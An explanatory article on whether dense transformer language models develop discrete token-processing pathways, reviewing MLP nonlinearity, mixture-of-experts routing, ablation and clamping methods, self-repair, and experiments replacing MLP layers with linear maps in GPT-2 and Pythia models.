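# Whether language models develop discrete processing pathways for different tokens

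## What a discrete pathway would be, and where a model could have one

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, and they come in two broad types. In a mixture-of-experts model, designers add routers to the layers. A router is a small component that sends each token to a few of the many sub-networks in its layer. A dense model has no router, so every token passes through the same weights in the same order. Training could still have arranged those weights so that some tokens trigger a different kind of computation from others. A discrete pathway is a distinct mode of processing that some tokens receive and others do not, with few tokens in between. Routing, the sorting of tokens into pathways, is explicit if designers built in a router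 and emergent if training produced the sorting without one.

### One token on its way through a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a 12-layer dense model that OpenAI released in 2019. When it processes the token "bank" in "she sat on the river bank", it starts with the token's embedding, a stored vector of 768 numbers. This embedding is the first value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. Each layer adds to the residual stream in two steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail.

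Each layer starts with attention, which is split across several heads. Each head computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones. It uses these weights to sum transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, then adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Only attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can pick up information from "river" only in this step. The second step is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately through a wide set of hidden units, or neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them per layer. A normalisation before each step keeps the vectors at a standard scale. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

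Researchers score the probabilities by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among 27 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 27.

An emergent pathway could exist at several places in this structure. A single neuron might activate for one class of tokens. A whole MLP might do a lot for some tokens and almost nothing for others. An extreme value in the residual stream at one position might change what all later layers do there. Or separate chains of heads and neurons across many layers might handle different kinds of prediction.

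### Why a neuron resembles a switch

The MLP of GPT-2 Small computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the token's vector after attention and normalisation. The matrix W_in has one row per neuron, and multiplying that row by x measures how strongly x points in the direction that training gave to the neuron. The vector b_in shifts each result up or down by a fixed amount. What comes out is the neuron's pre-activation. GELU, the nonlinear function, acts on each pre-activation separately. Each neuron also has a column in W_out, a vector of 768 numbers that enters the output in proportion to the neuron's value after GELU. The last term, b_out, is the same for every token. (Some recent models leave out the two b terms.)

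Without GELU, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and every token would go through the same linear map. Any token-dependent treatment inside an MLP therefore has to come from the nonlinear function.

GELU multiplies its input u by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u. For u = 3, that share is almost 1, and GELU(3) is about 3. For u = −3, it is about 0.1%, and GELU(−3) is about −0.004. A neuron therefore passes on a strongly positive pre-activation almost unchanged and contributes almost nothing when its pre-activation is strongly negative. When the pre-activation is closer to zero, the neuron passes on part of it. For example, GELU(0.5) is about 0.35 and GELU(−0.5) is about −0.15. Each neuron thus resembles a switch with a gradual transition between off and on.

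GELU's two regimes are not evidence of routing, because every neuron that uses GELU has them, even in a network with random weights. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, argues that the last layer of GPT-2 Small contains an on-off switch for tokens. He calls the two regimes well known and bases his argument on how particular neurons behave together. A threshold is not evidence by itself either. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1, but any cut-off produces two groups, just as a line at 180 centimetres divides any crowd into tall and short. And with 3,072 neurons in a layer, nearly every token could have its own on-off pattern, in which case the model would have no pathways in any useful sense.

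### Regions of the input space

A body of mathematics known as the spline view makes the same difficulty exact. It is simplest for ReLU, a harder-edged relative of GELU that outputs u when u is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron then cuts the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary, with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. All the boundaries together divide the space into tiles, and within one tile the same neurons are on. Write D for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For every input in the tile, the MLP reduces to

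MLP(x) = (W_out D W_in) x + (W_out D b_in + b_out)

which is a single linear map plus a constant. Another tile has another D, and so another map.

Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, point out that even modest networks have an enormous number of tiles and that continuity ties the maps of neighbouring tiles closely together. Crossing one boundary flips one entry of D, but the corresponding neuron's value is zero at the boundary, so the output does not jump. Having many tiles therefore does not imply having distinct modes, just as drawing a circle with a thousand short straight strokes does not give it distinct modes.

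This picture holds in a weaker form for networks closer to real language models. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) extends it to smooth functions by giving each input a probability for every region instead of assigning it to one. ReLU then becomes a unit that multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, as GELU does. Attention is harder to include. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer with piecewise-linear MLPs divides its space into such regions at every layer, but only for an input of a single token. A single token can attend only to itself, so attention becomes a fixed linear step.

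The MLP therefore applies different maps to different inputs whether or not it has discrete pathways. The mathematics doesn't determine where real tokens lie among the tiles. They might form a few widely separated clusters, with very different maps in each, or they might spread over regions whose maps change gradually from one to the next. In the second case, the MLP is approximating a smooth function, and the tiles are just the small pieces that make up the approximation. Balogh frames the question in similar terms, and only measurements on actual text can settle it.

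### Four conditions

The claim that a dense model has learned discrete pathways consists of four separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

1. Tokens separate into groups, with few in between. If researchers plot some measured quantity for many tokens, the plot should show two or more heaps with a thin stretch between them. A single broad heap that someone has cut in half does not count.
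2. The groups go through different processing. Different outputs are not enough, since one and the same linear map gives different outputs for a comma and a noun. The map from input to output has to differ.
3. An identifiable component decides the group. Changing that component's value should move a token from one mode to the other. A fuel light goes on when the tank is low, but unscrewing the bulb does not fill the tank, and a neuron can accompany a grouping in the same way without bringing it about.
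4. The model's performance depends on the decision. Predictions should get worse when researchers override the sorting, whether by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or by clamping, which holds an activation at a chosen value or within a chosen range. The damage should also exceed what similar interference does elsewhere in the model.

A layer can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, an MLP might apply a small correction to most tokens and a large one to a few, with a continuous range in between. That would show how the layer's processing varies across tokens, but it would not be a discrete pathway.

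### Explicit routing, for comparison

Mixture-of-experts models illustrate the conditions with routing that is built in. A layer has anywhere from a handful to several hundred expert MLPs instead of a single MLP. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert and keeps the few experts with the highest scores. The layer runs only those experts on the token and adds up their outputs, using weights from a softmax over the scores.

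The third condition holds here by construction, and Mohamud and colleagues provide evidence on the fourth. They trained models with about the depth and width of GPT-2 Small and varied only the routing. Each layer had eight experts, two of which processed each token. Perplexity on the WikiText test was 26.7 with a learned router. With experts picked at random it was 34.6, slightly worse than the 33.6 of a dense model without experts, so the extra weights didn't help without useful sorting. Yet a router whose matrix stayed frozen at random values reached 27.0, and a version with no router matrix, which used eight of the 768 numbers in the token's vector directly as scores, reached 27.4. The rest of the network had learned to produce vectors that these routers could sort well. These models are small, and they still have separate experts and a hard choice between them. But they show that the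 token's vector can contain the information needed for sorting, with no dedicated part to compute it, which makes emergent routing in a dense model slightly more plausible.

Explicit routing meets the first condition less neatly than one might expect. Choosing 8 of 256 experts allows about 400 trillion combinations, and when a token's eighth and ninth highest scores nearly tie, a small change in either can switch the combination. The stability of the choice for a given token therefore matters. An early study of an open model, OpenMoE, concluded that token identity determines the choice, whatever the context.

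In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) tested that layer by layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and picks 8 of 256 experts in each. They had the model write the same C sorting function repeatedly, collected 851 complete programs, and lined up their matching positions. For each pair of positions, they divided the number of experts in common by the number used by either. Two sets of eight that share six experts score 0.6, and randomly drawn sets average 0.016.

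| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, differing programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 |

In the first layer, the same token goes to mostly the same experts. By the middle layers, this overlap drops to about 0.6, or below 0.5 where the surrounding code differs, while different tokens share more experts than they did at the start. Hayashi and colleagues also describe a partial recovery of same-token overlap in the deep layers, but this seems less certain because the lowest value they list for differing programs is 0.401, in layer 38. These results come from one model and one prompt. Because every program continued the same prompt, the contexts were more alike than in ordinary text, so overlap for the same token in unrelated documents could well be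 lower.

Other work also indicates that even built-in routes depend on context as well as on the token. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared about a thousand pairs of sentences that share a word, in DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models. The experts chosen for the shared word overlapped less when its sense differed between the two sentences, and the gap was wider in the intermediate layers. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed the colon through the 48 layers of another Qwen model. The colon went through visibly different sequences of experts depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced what followed, or separated hours from minutes.

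Tokens that share a route also need not have one thing in common. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 input features that best predicted the selection of each expert in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and grouped them by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group if the expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were scattered at random. The exact figure depends on machine-written descriptions of the features and on how finely they are grouped, but it is far from one. Emergent pathways should not be held to a stricter standard than experts, so the groups in the first condition need not be ones that a person could name.

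Uneven use of paths is also weak evidence for discrete pathways. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) built networks in which a token can visit modules in any order, and found a few very common paths and many rare ones. Paths through an untrained network had a similar distribution.

In a mixture-of-experts model, one can look for discrete pathways at the router. Its scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so Ye and colleagues could split the vector exactly into a part that affects the choice of experts and a part that cannot. At every layer of all six models they examined, the token's identity lay mainly in the part that cannot affect the choice. The other part held almost none of it in the middle layers and somewhat more in the earliest and final layers. They suspect that dense models are under the same pressure to separate the information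 that steers processing from the content being processed, but this is conjecture, since their method starts from the router's weights and dense models have no router. In a dense MLP, the same vector determines which neurons switch on and supplies the content that those neurons transform. To find a component that sorts tokens there, researchers have to change candidate components one at a time and measure the effect on the tokens.

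## How ablation and clamping test whether a route is needed

To test a component, researchers run the model up to some point, overwrite one of its internal values, and run the remaining layers with the new value in place. They then compare the predictions with those of an unmodified run. The methods use different new values, and the choice affects what the result can show.

### Ways to overwrite a value

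- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, uses an average over 20,000 samples, computed separately for each position in the text.
- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component had on some other text, usually a random one.
- Clamping to a value holds an activation at a number of the researcher's choosing.
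- Clamping to a range changes an activation only if it falls outside the range, by moving it to the nearest edge. With a range of −1 to 2, an activation of 5 becomes 2, and one of 0.5 stays as it is.
- Patching from another token inserts the activation of a particular token, which the researcher picks because it differs from the first in a known way.

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a component's output usually stays around 5, the later layers have never received a 0. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a practical consequence. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts it needed for one task, they had to keep more parts with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

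Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They pair each text with a counterpart that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a component has the value a on the text and a′ on the counterpart, and m is the midpoint between them. Replacing a with some value v then has the strength

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

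A λ of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its own value and its counterpart's, and −1 gives it the counterpart's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false version. Setting it to zero is equivalent to a λ of −1 on the true statement and a λ of 1 on the false one, where nothing changes. An experimenter who zeroes a neuron for every token may therefore be testing it only on the tokens where it was active.

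Overwriting a component's value can test whether that value is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Ablation tests necessity by removing the component's usual value and checking whether the behaviour suffers. To test sufficiency, given the rest of the model, researchers use patching or clamping to a specific value to insert the value where it was missing, then check whether the behaviour appears. Clamping to a range is a narrower test of necessity, since it removes only unusually high or low values.

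### A switch, a copy and a spare

Suppose a layer treats each token in one of two ways:

output = g · a(x) + (1 − g) · b(x)

Here x is a single number, a(x) is x + 10, and b(x) is 2x. The unit g is 1 for some tokens and 0 for the others. Token P has x = 3 and g = 1, so its output is 13. Token Q has x = 4 and g = 0, so its output is 8. A third unit, r, always has the same value as g, but nothing in the formula depends on r.

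In a recording of the layer's activity, r and g predict a token's mode equally well, but intervening on them has different effects. Setting r to zero leaves the outputs at 13 and 8. Flipping g changes them to 6 and 14, because P now goes through b and Q through a. In this layer, r is an indicator neuron, whose activity shows a token's mode but does not set it. The unit g is a control neuron, because changing its value switches a token to the other mode.

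The result for g also depends on the method. If one token in five has g = 1, the average of g is 0.2, and the outputs are as follows.

| Value given to g | Output for P | Output for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 13 | 8 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 6 | 8 |
| 0.2 (mean ablation) | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| The other token's value (patching) | 6 | 14 |

Mean ablation changes both outputs, but it puts both tokens into a blend of the two modes that never normally occurs. Only patching moves each token fully into the other mode.

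Suppose g is replaced with two units, g₁ and g₂, which always have the same value, and the larger of the two sets the mode. For P, setting either unit to zero changes nothing, because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero drops the output to 6. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. But raising either one to 1 for Q changes its output to 14, so each unit is sufficient to put a token into mode a, even though neither is necessary to keep it there. A null result from removing one neuron is therefore ambiguous. The null result for neuron 2123 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, taken alone, could mean that the neuron is an indicator or that another neuron can do the same job.

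### Forcing the switch the wrong way

If g is a control neuron, clamping it to 1 sends every token through a, and clamping it to 0 sends every token through b. Call the tokens that normally have g = 1 group A and the rest group B, and write L_A(0) for the average loss of group A with g clamped to 0. If the model's predictions also benefit from the sorting, then

L_A(0) > L_A(1) and L_B(1) > L_B(0)

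Each group does worse under the setting that is wrong for it, which is harmless to the other group. General damage to the layer would tend instead to hurt both groups under both settings, or make the same setting worse for both.

A rise in loss doesn't show that group A has received group B's treatment, since breaking the layer would also raise the loss. Researchers have to check group A's outputs against group B's map. Forcing g to 0 makes P's output 6, twice its x, as b prescribes. P's output differs from Q's, which is 8, because P keeps its own input. In a real layer, researchers can fit a map from inputs to outputs on group B in undisturbed runs, then test whether it predicts group A's outputs after they force the switch. If neither group's map fits, the intervention has probably damaged the layer instead of rerouting the tokens.

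Removing a whole layer for one group of tokens is a much weaker test. For example, a layer that computes 2x for every token has no modes. Removing it eliminates an output of 20 for a token with x = 10 and an output of 2 for a token with x = 1. This may harm the model's prediction at the first token far more, but it shows only that the layer matters more for that token.

Even a built-in router can fail tests of this kind. In *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers*, Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers with a gate that divides tokens between a part of the network that uses little computation and a part that uses more. They masked the 20% of tokens that the gate ranked as most important, then the bottom 20%, then random samples, and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one gate, which started from a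 list of function words, gave drops of 0.115 for the top tokens and 0.122 for the bottom ones. Its ranking did not separate important tokens from unimportant ones, though the model's accuracy was normal. A gate that learned its ranking from context gave drops of 0.123 and 0.010. But in a version that sent only selected tokens to the part that uses more computation, choosing them at random lowered accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. A gate can therefore sort tokens by a real difference between them even if the model's performance depends little on that sorting.

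### When other components repair the damage

Real models contain spares like g₂, as well as components whose output changes when an earlier one is ablated. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They resample-ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and tracked the logit (the score before softmax) of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated attention in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit but now lowered it less.

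Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where the direct effect is the amount that the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the original effect. Some of it involved no change in any head or neuron. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, as a rough figure.

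The best-known case is a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally work against the answer and do so less after the removal.

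A backup would matter for the question of discrete pathways if it were a second route that opened only when the first one failed. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components are always active and respond in proportion to the signal they receive. They disturbed one or two key neurons by varying amounts in four models that were judging statements true or false. If a component switched on, its response would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. For 68 of the 81 later directions they examined, the response had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths well. In the name-copying task, seven of ten heads also followed a line. Five points within the natural range count against a sharp switch, though they can't rule out every gentle curve. Rushing and Nanda had also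 seen the supposed backup heads copying names on other texts with nothing removed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) extends the measurements to GPT-2 XL, where removing ten heads that retrieve information from the text led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from remaining components that contributed more to the answer, so weaker suppression was not the main source. Repair also appeared in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, when the heads stayed active but their weights were stored at only 4 bits each. This fits a graded response better than a backup that activates only after a complete failure.

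How much a model compensates may depend on its training. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) trained two small models with the same architecture, but one had to predict the next token at every layer as well as at the end. Removing a pair of heads lowered the probability of correct capitalisation by 11.4 percentage points in the model trained at every layer and by 2.1 in the other. Kerce reports that the effect of removing heads was 5 to 23 times as large in the first model across three tasks, but the evidence is weak. The capitalisation test had only eight cases, and the ratio of 23 comes from changes of 1.15 and 0.05 points on a task where removing the heads improved the predictions.

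Removing suspected backups together partly solves this problem, but removing more components also does more damage of every kind. An equal-damage control separates the effect of losing particular components from the effect of general damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three name-copying heads in depth, in the harm their removal caused and in how much it shifted the model's output. They then ranked all other heads by how much their importance grew after the removal. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 when the name-copying heads were removed and 0.40 when the matched sets were removed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. Experiments that clamp the negative inputs of a few neurons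 in larger models also use equal-damage controls.

### When the inserted value never occurs

Ablation can put a model in an internal state that no text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Choosing a natural replacement value helps, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why with a simple case. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that, with enough patches, this happens for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the neurons.

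Pushing activations outside their natural region is harmless if the later layers are insensitive to the shift, but it is a serious problem if the shift activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses. An experimenter could then force a supposed switch, see the model process tokens differently as predicted, and still be wrong about how it normally sorts them.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small up to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed later layers into unusual states. By turning the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions had relied on them. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones did not help identify these interventions. On a task about "he" and "she", interventions that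 worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did.

Clamping to a range worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron on prompts with the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention with the neurons clamped to those ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected the planted pathways with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, on the same scale as before, if the pathways drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

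In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended on out-of-range activity. The exception was an unusual procedure in Qwen2.5-7B, in which an optimiser searched for an effective direction but could not use the most important natural ones. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity. These results are only partly reassuring about ordinary patching, because the check missed almost all of the planted pathways that relied on unnatural combinations.

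The practical control is to take replacement values from real tokens, use several donors, and check whether the effect persists when later neurons are clamped to their natural ranges. It also helps to check how the ablation affects normalisation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M and found that zero ablation reduced the scale of the residual stream on all the tokens where the head mattered most. Mean ablation reduced it on 98.75% of those tokens, and resample ablation on 90.66%. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

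### When the groups were never equally difficult

Suppose a model has an average loss of 1 on commas and 5 on rare names. An intervention that adds 0.2 to both losses raises perplexity from 2.7 to 3.3 on the commas and from 148 to 181 on the names. The increase in perplexity is about fifty times as large for the names, although the change in loss is the same. Researchers should therefore compare changes in loss, or ratios of perplexities.

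Two groups of tokens can respond differently to any intervention if the model is more certain about one group than the other. When the model is almost certain of the correct token, that token scores far above the alternatives, so a disturbance that would change a closer prediction may barely affect it. One remedy is to compare tokens from the two groups that had a similar loss before the intervention. Another is to apply the same intervention to random neurons in the same layer. If disturbing random neurons raises the loss of group A twice as much as that of group B, then getting the same result from a candidate switch is not evidence that the switch has a special role in processing group A.

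Random neurons are a weak control, however, because removing most of them has little effect. A candidate could stand out simply because it is influential. A more informative test chooses other neurons, or scales the disturbance to them, so that the total rise in loss is equal, and then compares how that rise is divided between the groups of tokens. A real switch should also show the reversal between its two settings, which a difference in difficulty alone does not explain.

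### Moving gradually between two tokens

Flipping a candidate switch doesn't reveal whether the change from one mode to the other is abrupt. An interpolation test looks at the steps in between. Take two texts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and record the activation at that token in an early layer. Then replace it with a series of blends that lead from the first activation to the second, and run the rest of the model on each. If A and B are the outputs for the original texts and y is the output for a blend, the quantity

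d = ‖y − A‖ / (‖y − A‖ + ‖y − B‖)

rises from 0 to 1 along the way, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

In GPT-2 Large, d rises fairly steadily for some pairs of texts. For others, it hardly changes at first, rises steeply somewhere in the middle, and then levels off. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. Holding every MLP's output at its average over the blends removes them, while doing the same to attention has little effect, so the plateaus depend on the MLPs. More neurons also switch between positive and negative outputs in the steep part, so the path crosses more boundaries between the tiles described earlier.

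Plateaus that look like discrete modes build up gradually over many layers. Suppose each of ten layers enlarges small differences by a factor of 1.3 near the middle of the path and shrinks them by a factor of 0.9 near the ends. After ten layers, differences near the middle are about 14 times their original size, and those near the ends are about a third of theirs. The model as a whole then has a sharp boundary, although no single layer contains a switch. To attribute a jump to one layer, researchers have to interpolate at that layer's input and measure at its output.

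Interpolation can also miss discrete modes. In the toy layer, moving g gradually from 0 to 1 moves P's output from 6 to 13 in a straight line, but the modes are still discrete because no actual token has a g between 0 and 1. Interpolation measures how the model responds to intermediate activations, many of which may never occur on real text, so researchers also have to count how many real tokens lie along the steep part of the curve.

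## Replacing a layer with a linear map for some tokens

If an MLP hardly uses its nonlinear function on some tokens, a linear map should be able to replace it for those tokens. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tested this in six dense models, two from the GPT-2 family and four from the Pythia family. It replaced MLPs with linear maps, first for every token and then only for tokens that a small classifier picked out.

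### Fitting the linear map

To build a substitute for one MLP, Balogh recorded its input x and output y at 10,000 positions in Wikipedia text. He then computed the matrix W and vector b that bring

ŷ = W x + b

as close as possible to y. In least squares, this means the smallest total of ‖y − ŷ‖² over all the positions. (He also added a slight penalty on large weights, to keep the computation stable.) The solution comes from a formula, so the map needs no training. This matters because Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found that a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps explained only about 25% of the variance in one MLP's output, while the exact solution explained 95%.

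The difference y − ŷ is the nonlinear residual, the part of the output that the best linear map fails to reproduce. For example, if an MLP with a single input maps 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 5, the best-fit line is 2.5x − 0.5. It gives −0.5, 2 and 4.5, so the residuals are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The largest residual is at input 1, even though the outputs for 0 and 1 follow y = x exactly and only the output for 2 departs from it. A token's residual depends on the other tokens in the fit, so a large residual doesn't show that the MLP processed that token differently.

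Whipp measured how much of each MLP's output variance the linear map explains on text not used to fit it. In GPT-2 Small, counting layers from 0, the map explained 99.6% in layer 2, 22% in layer 8 and 71% in layer 11, the last. The layer 2 figure overstates how well the map fits, because one direction in that layer's output varies so much that it dominates the total. For the layer's median output dimension, the map explained only 16%.

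Simple formulas capture little of what the linear map misses. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh fitted polynomials of up to degree 7 to this residual in GPT-2 Small, using the 10% of tokens where the residual was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of it in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Whipp added products of input features to the linear map in 36 layers of three models, which typically improved the fit by less than one percentage point. Balogh interprets the poor polynomial fit as a sign of on-off switching, but polynomials could fit a sum of thousands of gently curved units just as poorly.

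### The cost of replacing one layer

When Balogh used the linear map for every token in one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged, perplexity rose by these amounts.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8: 1.6% | layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | layer 5: 0.38% | layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: 8.6% | layer 2: 117.9% |
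| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: 3.1% | layer 6: 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: 7.4% | layer 2: 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10: 1.9% | layer 0: 513.2% |

Balogh's figures don't support his claim that replacing a layer with a linear map does serious damage only at the first and last layers of GPT-2 Medium, or that this pattern repeats exactly across model sizes. His sweep of GPT-2 Medium starts at layer 1, so it omits the first layer, layer 0. In GPT-2 Large, replacing layer 0 degrades performance by only 1.8%, and the most damaging layer to replace is four layers before the last. The description fits Pythia-2.8B better, where replacing layers at either end does serious damage and replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades performance by less than 4%. The median degradation falls with size within the Pythia family, but layer 0 does not follow that trend. Replacing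 it degrades performance by 16.9% in the smallest model, then by 9.5%, 27.1% and 513% as the models get larger.

Some of these numbers may also depend on details of the fit. Balogh and Whipp both found that the replacement adds 50 to 60 points of perplexity at layer 2 of Pythia-160M. But at layer 0, Whipp found an increase of 52 points, while Balogh found an increase of 16.9%, or about 8 points.

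Replacing an MLP with a linear map raises perplexity much less in GPT-2 than in Pythia, and the layout of the layers can't be the whole explanation. Balogh suggests that layout is responsible because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP can't use attention's output from the same layer and may have to do more nonlinear work itself. But llama-160m, another of Whipp's models, runs attention first, as GPT-2 does, and replacing the MLP in its layer 0 added 76 points to a perplexity of about 41.

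The llama-160m result is also odd because the linear map explained 96% of that MLP's output variance. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, it explained only 79%, yet the replacement added just 2.6 points. A closer approximation can therefore do more harm than a looser one, depending on how much later layers depend on the part of the output that the map misses.

A small rise in perplexity may also mean that the MLP contributed little in the first place. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh reports that deleting the last MLP of GPT-2 Small raises perplexity by 16.9%. If deleting the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium would raise it by about as much, a linear map that raises perplexity by 12.3% recovers only around a quarter of the MLP's contribution. This comparison is rough because it involves two different models.

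### A gate for each token

Balogh's next step was to let a gate choose between the MLP and the linear map at each position. The simplest version computes

s = w · x + c

where w has one weight for each dimension of x, and c is a bias. In GPT-2 Medium, this comes to 1,025 numbers. If s is positive, the token goes through the linear map, and otherwise it goes through the MLP.

To train the gate, Balogh ran the model with the MLP and with the linear map, then subtracted the first loss from the second. He labelled the half of positions with the lowest difference as suitable for the map and the rest as needing the MLP. In layers where the map almost never gave a lower loss, he used the lowest quarter instead. The two classes therefore come from his cut-off. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median difference was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45, as one would expect from a distribution with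 a single peak and a long tail. Positions at 0.002 and 0.004 get opposite labels even though the choice hardly matters for either.

By a rough estimate, the gate still chooses positions better than random selection would. In GPT-2 Medium it sent about 40% of positions to the linear map on average. In layer 9, the best case, it sent 35% there and perplexity fell by 0.10%. Balogh does not compare this with random choices, but using the map at every position in any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, so using it at a random 35% would raise perplexity by about 0.6% to 0.9%.

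It is less certain whether layer 9 really works better with the gate. Balogh tried four gate designs in each of 23 layers and kept the best one per layer. In 4 layers, the best gate brought perplexity slightly below the original. With that many attempts, a few tiny improvements could be luck. In GPT-2 Large, 11 of 36 layers improved, by at most 0.25%. Only one tested layer in the Pythia family improved, by 0.13%.

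### Several layers together

All of these perplexity changes are for one layer at a time. Balogh estimates that switching on the best gate in every layer of GPT-2 Medium would save about 21% of the model's computation, but he doesn't report the perplexity for that setup.

Balogh's other experiments suggest that replacing several MLPs together raises perplexity by more than the single-layer results predict. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by less than 3%. If these increases multiplied, replacing all twelve would raise it by at most 43%, since 1.03¹² is about 1.43. The actual increase was 246%. For layers 10 to 13, the same calculation gives at most 13%, and the actual increase was 17.9%. The text samples differed, so the comparison is approximate. One likely reason for the larger increases is that Balogh fitted each map to inputs from an intact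 model, but when several MLPs are replaced, the later maps receive inputs that earlier maps have distorted. Self-repair may also keep the single-layer increases small, because the other eleven MLPs are still available to compensate when only one is replaced.

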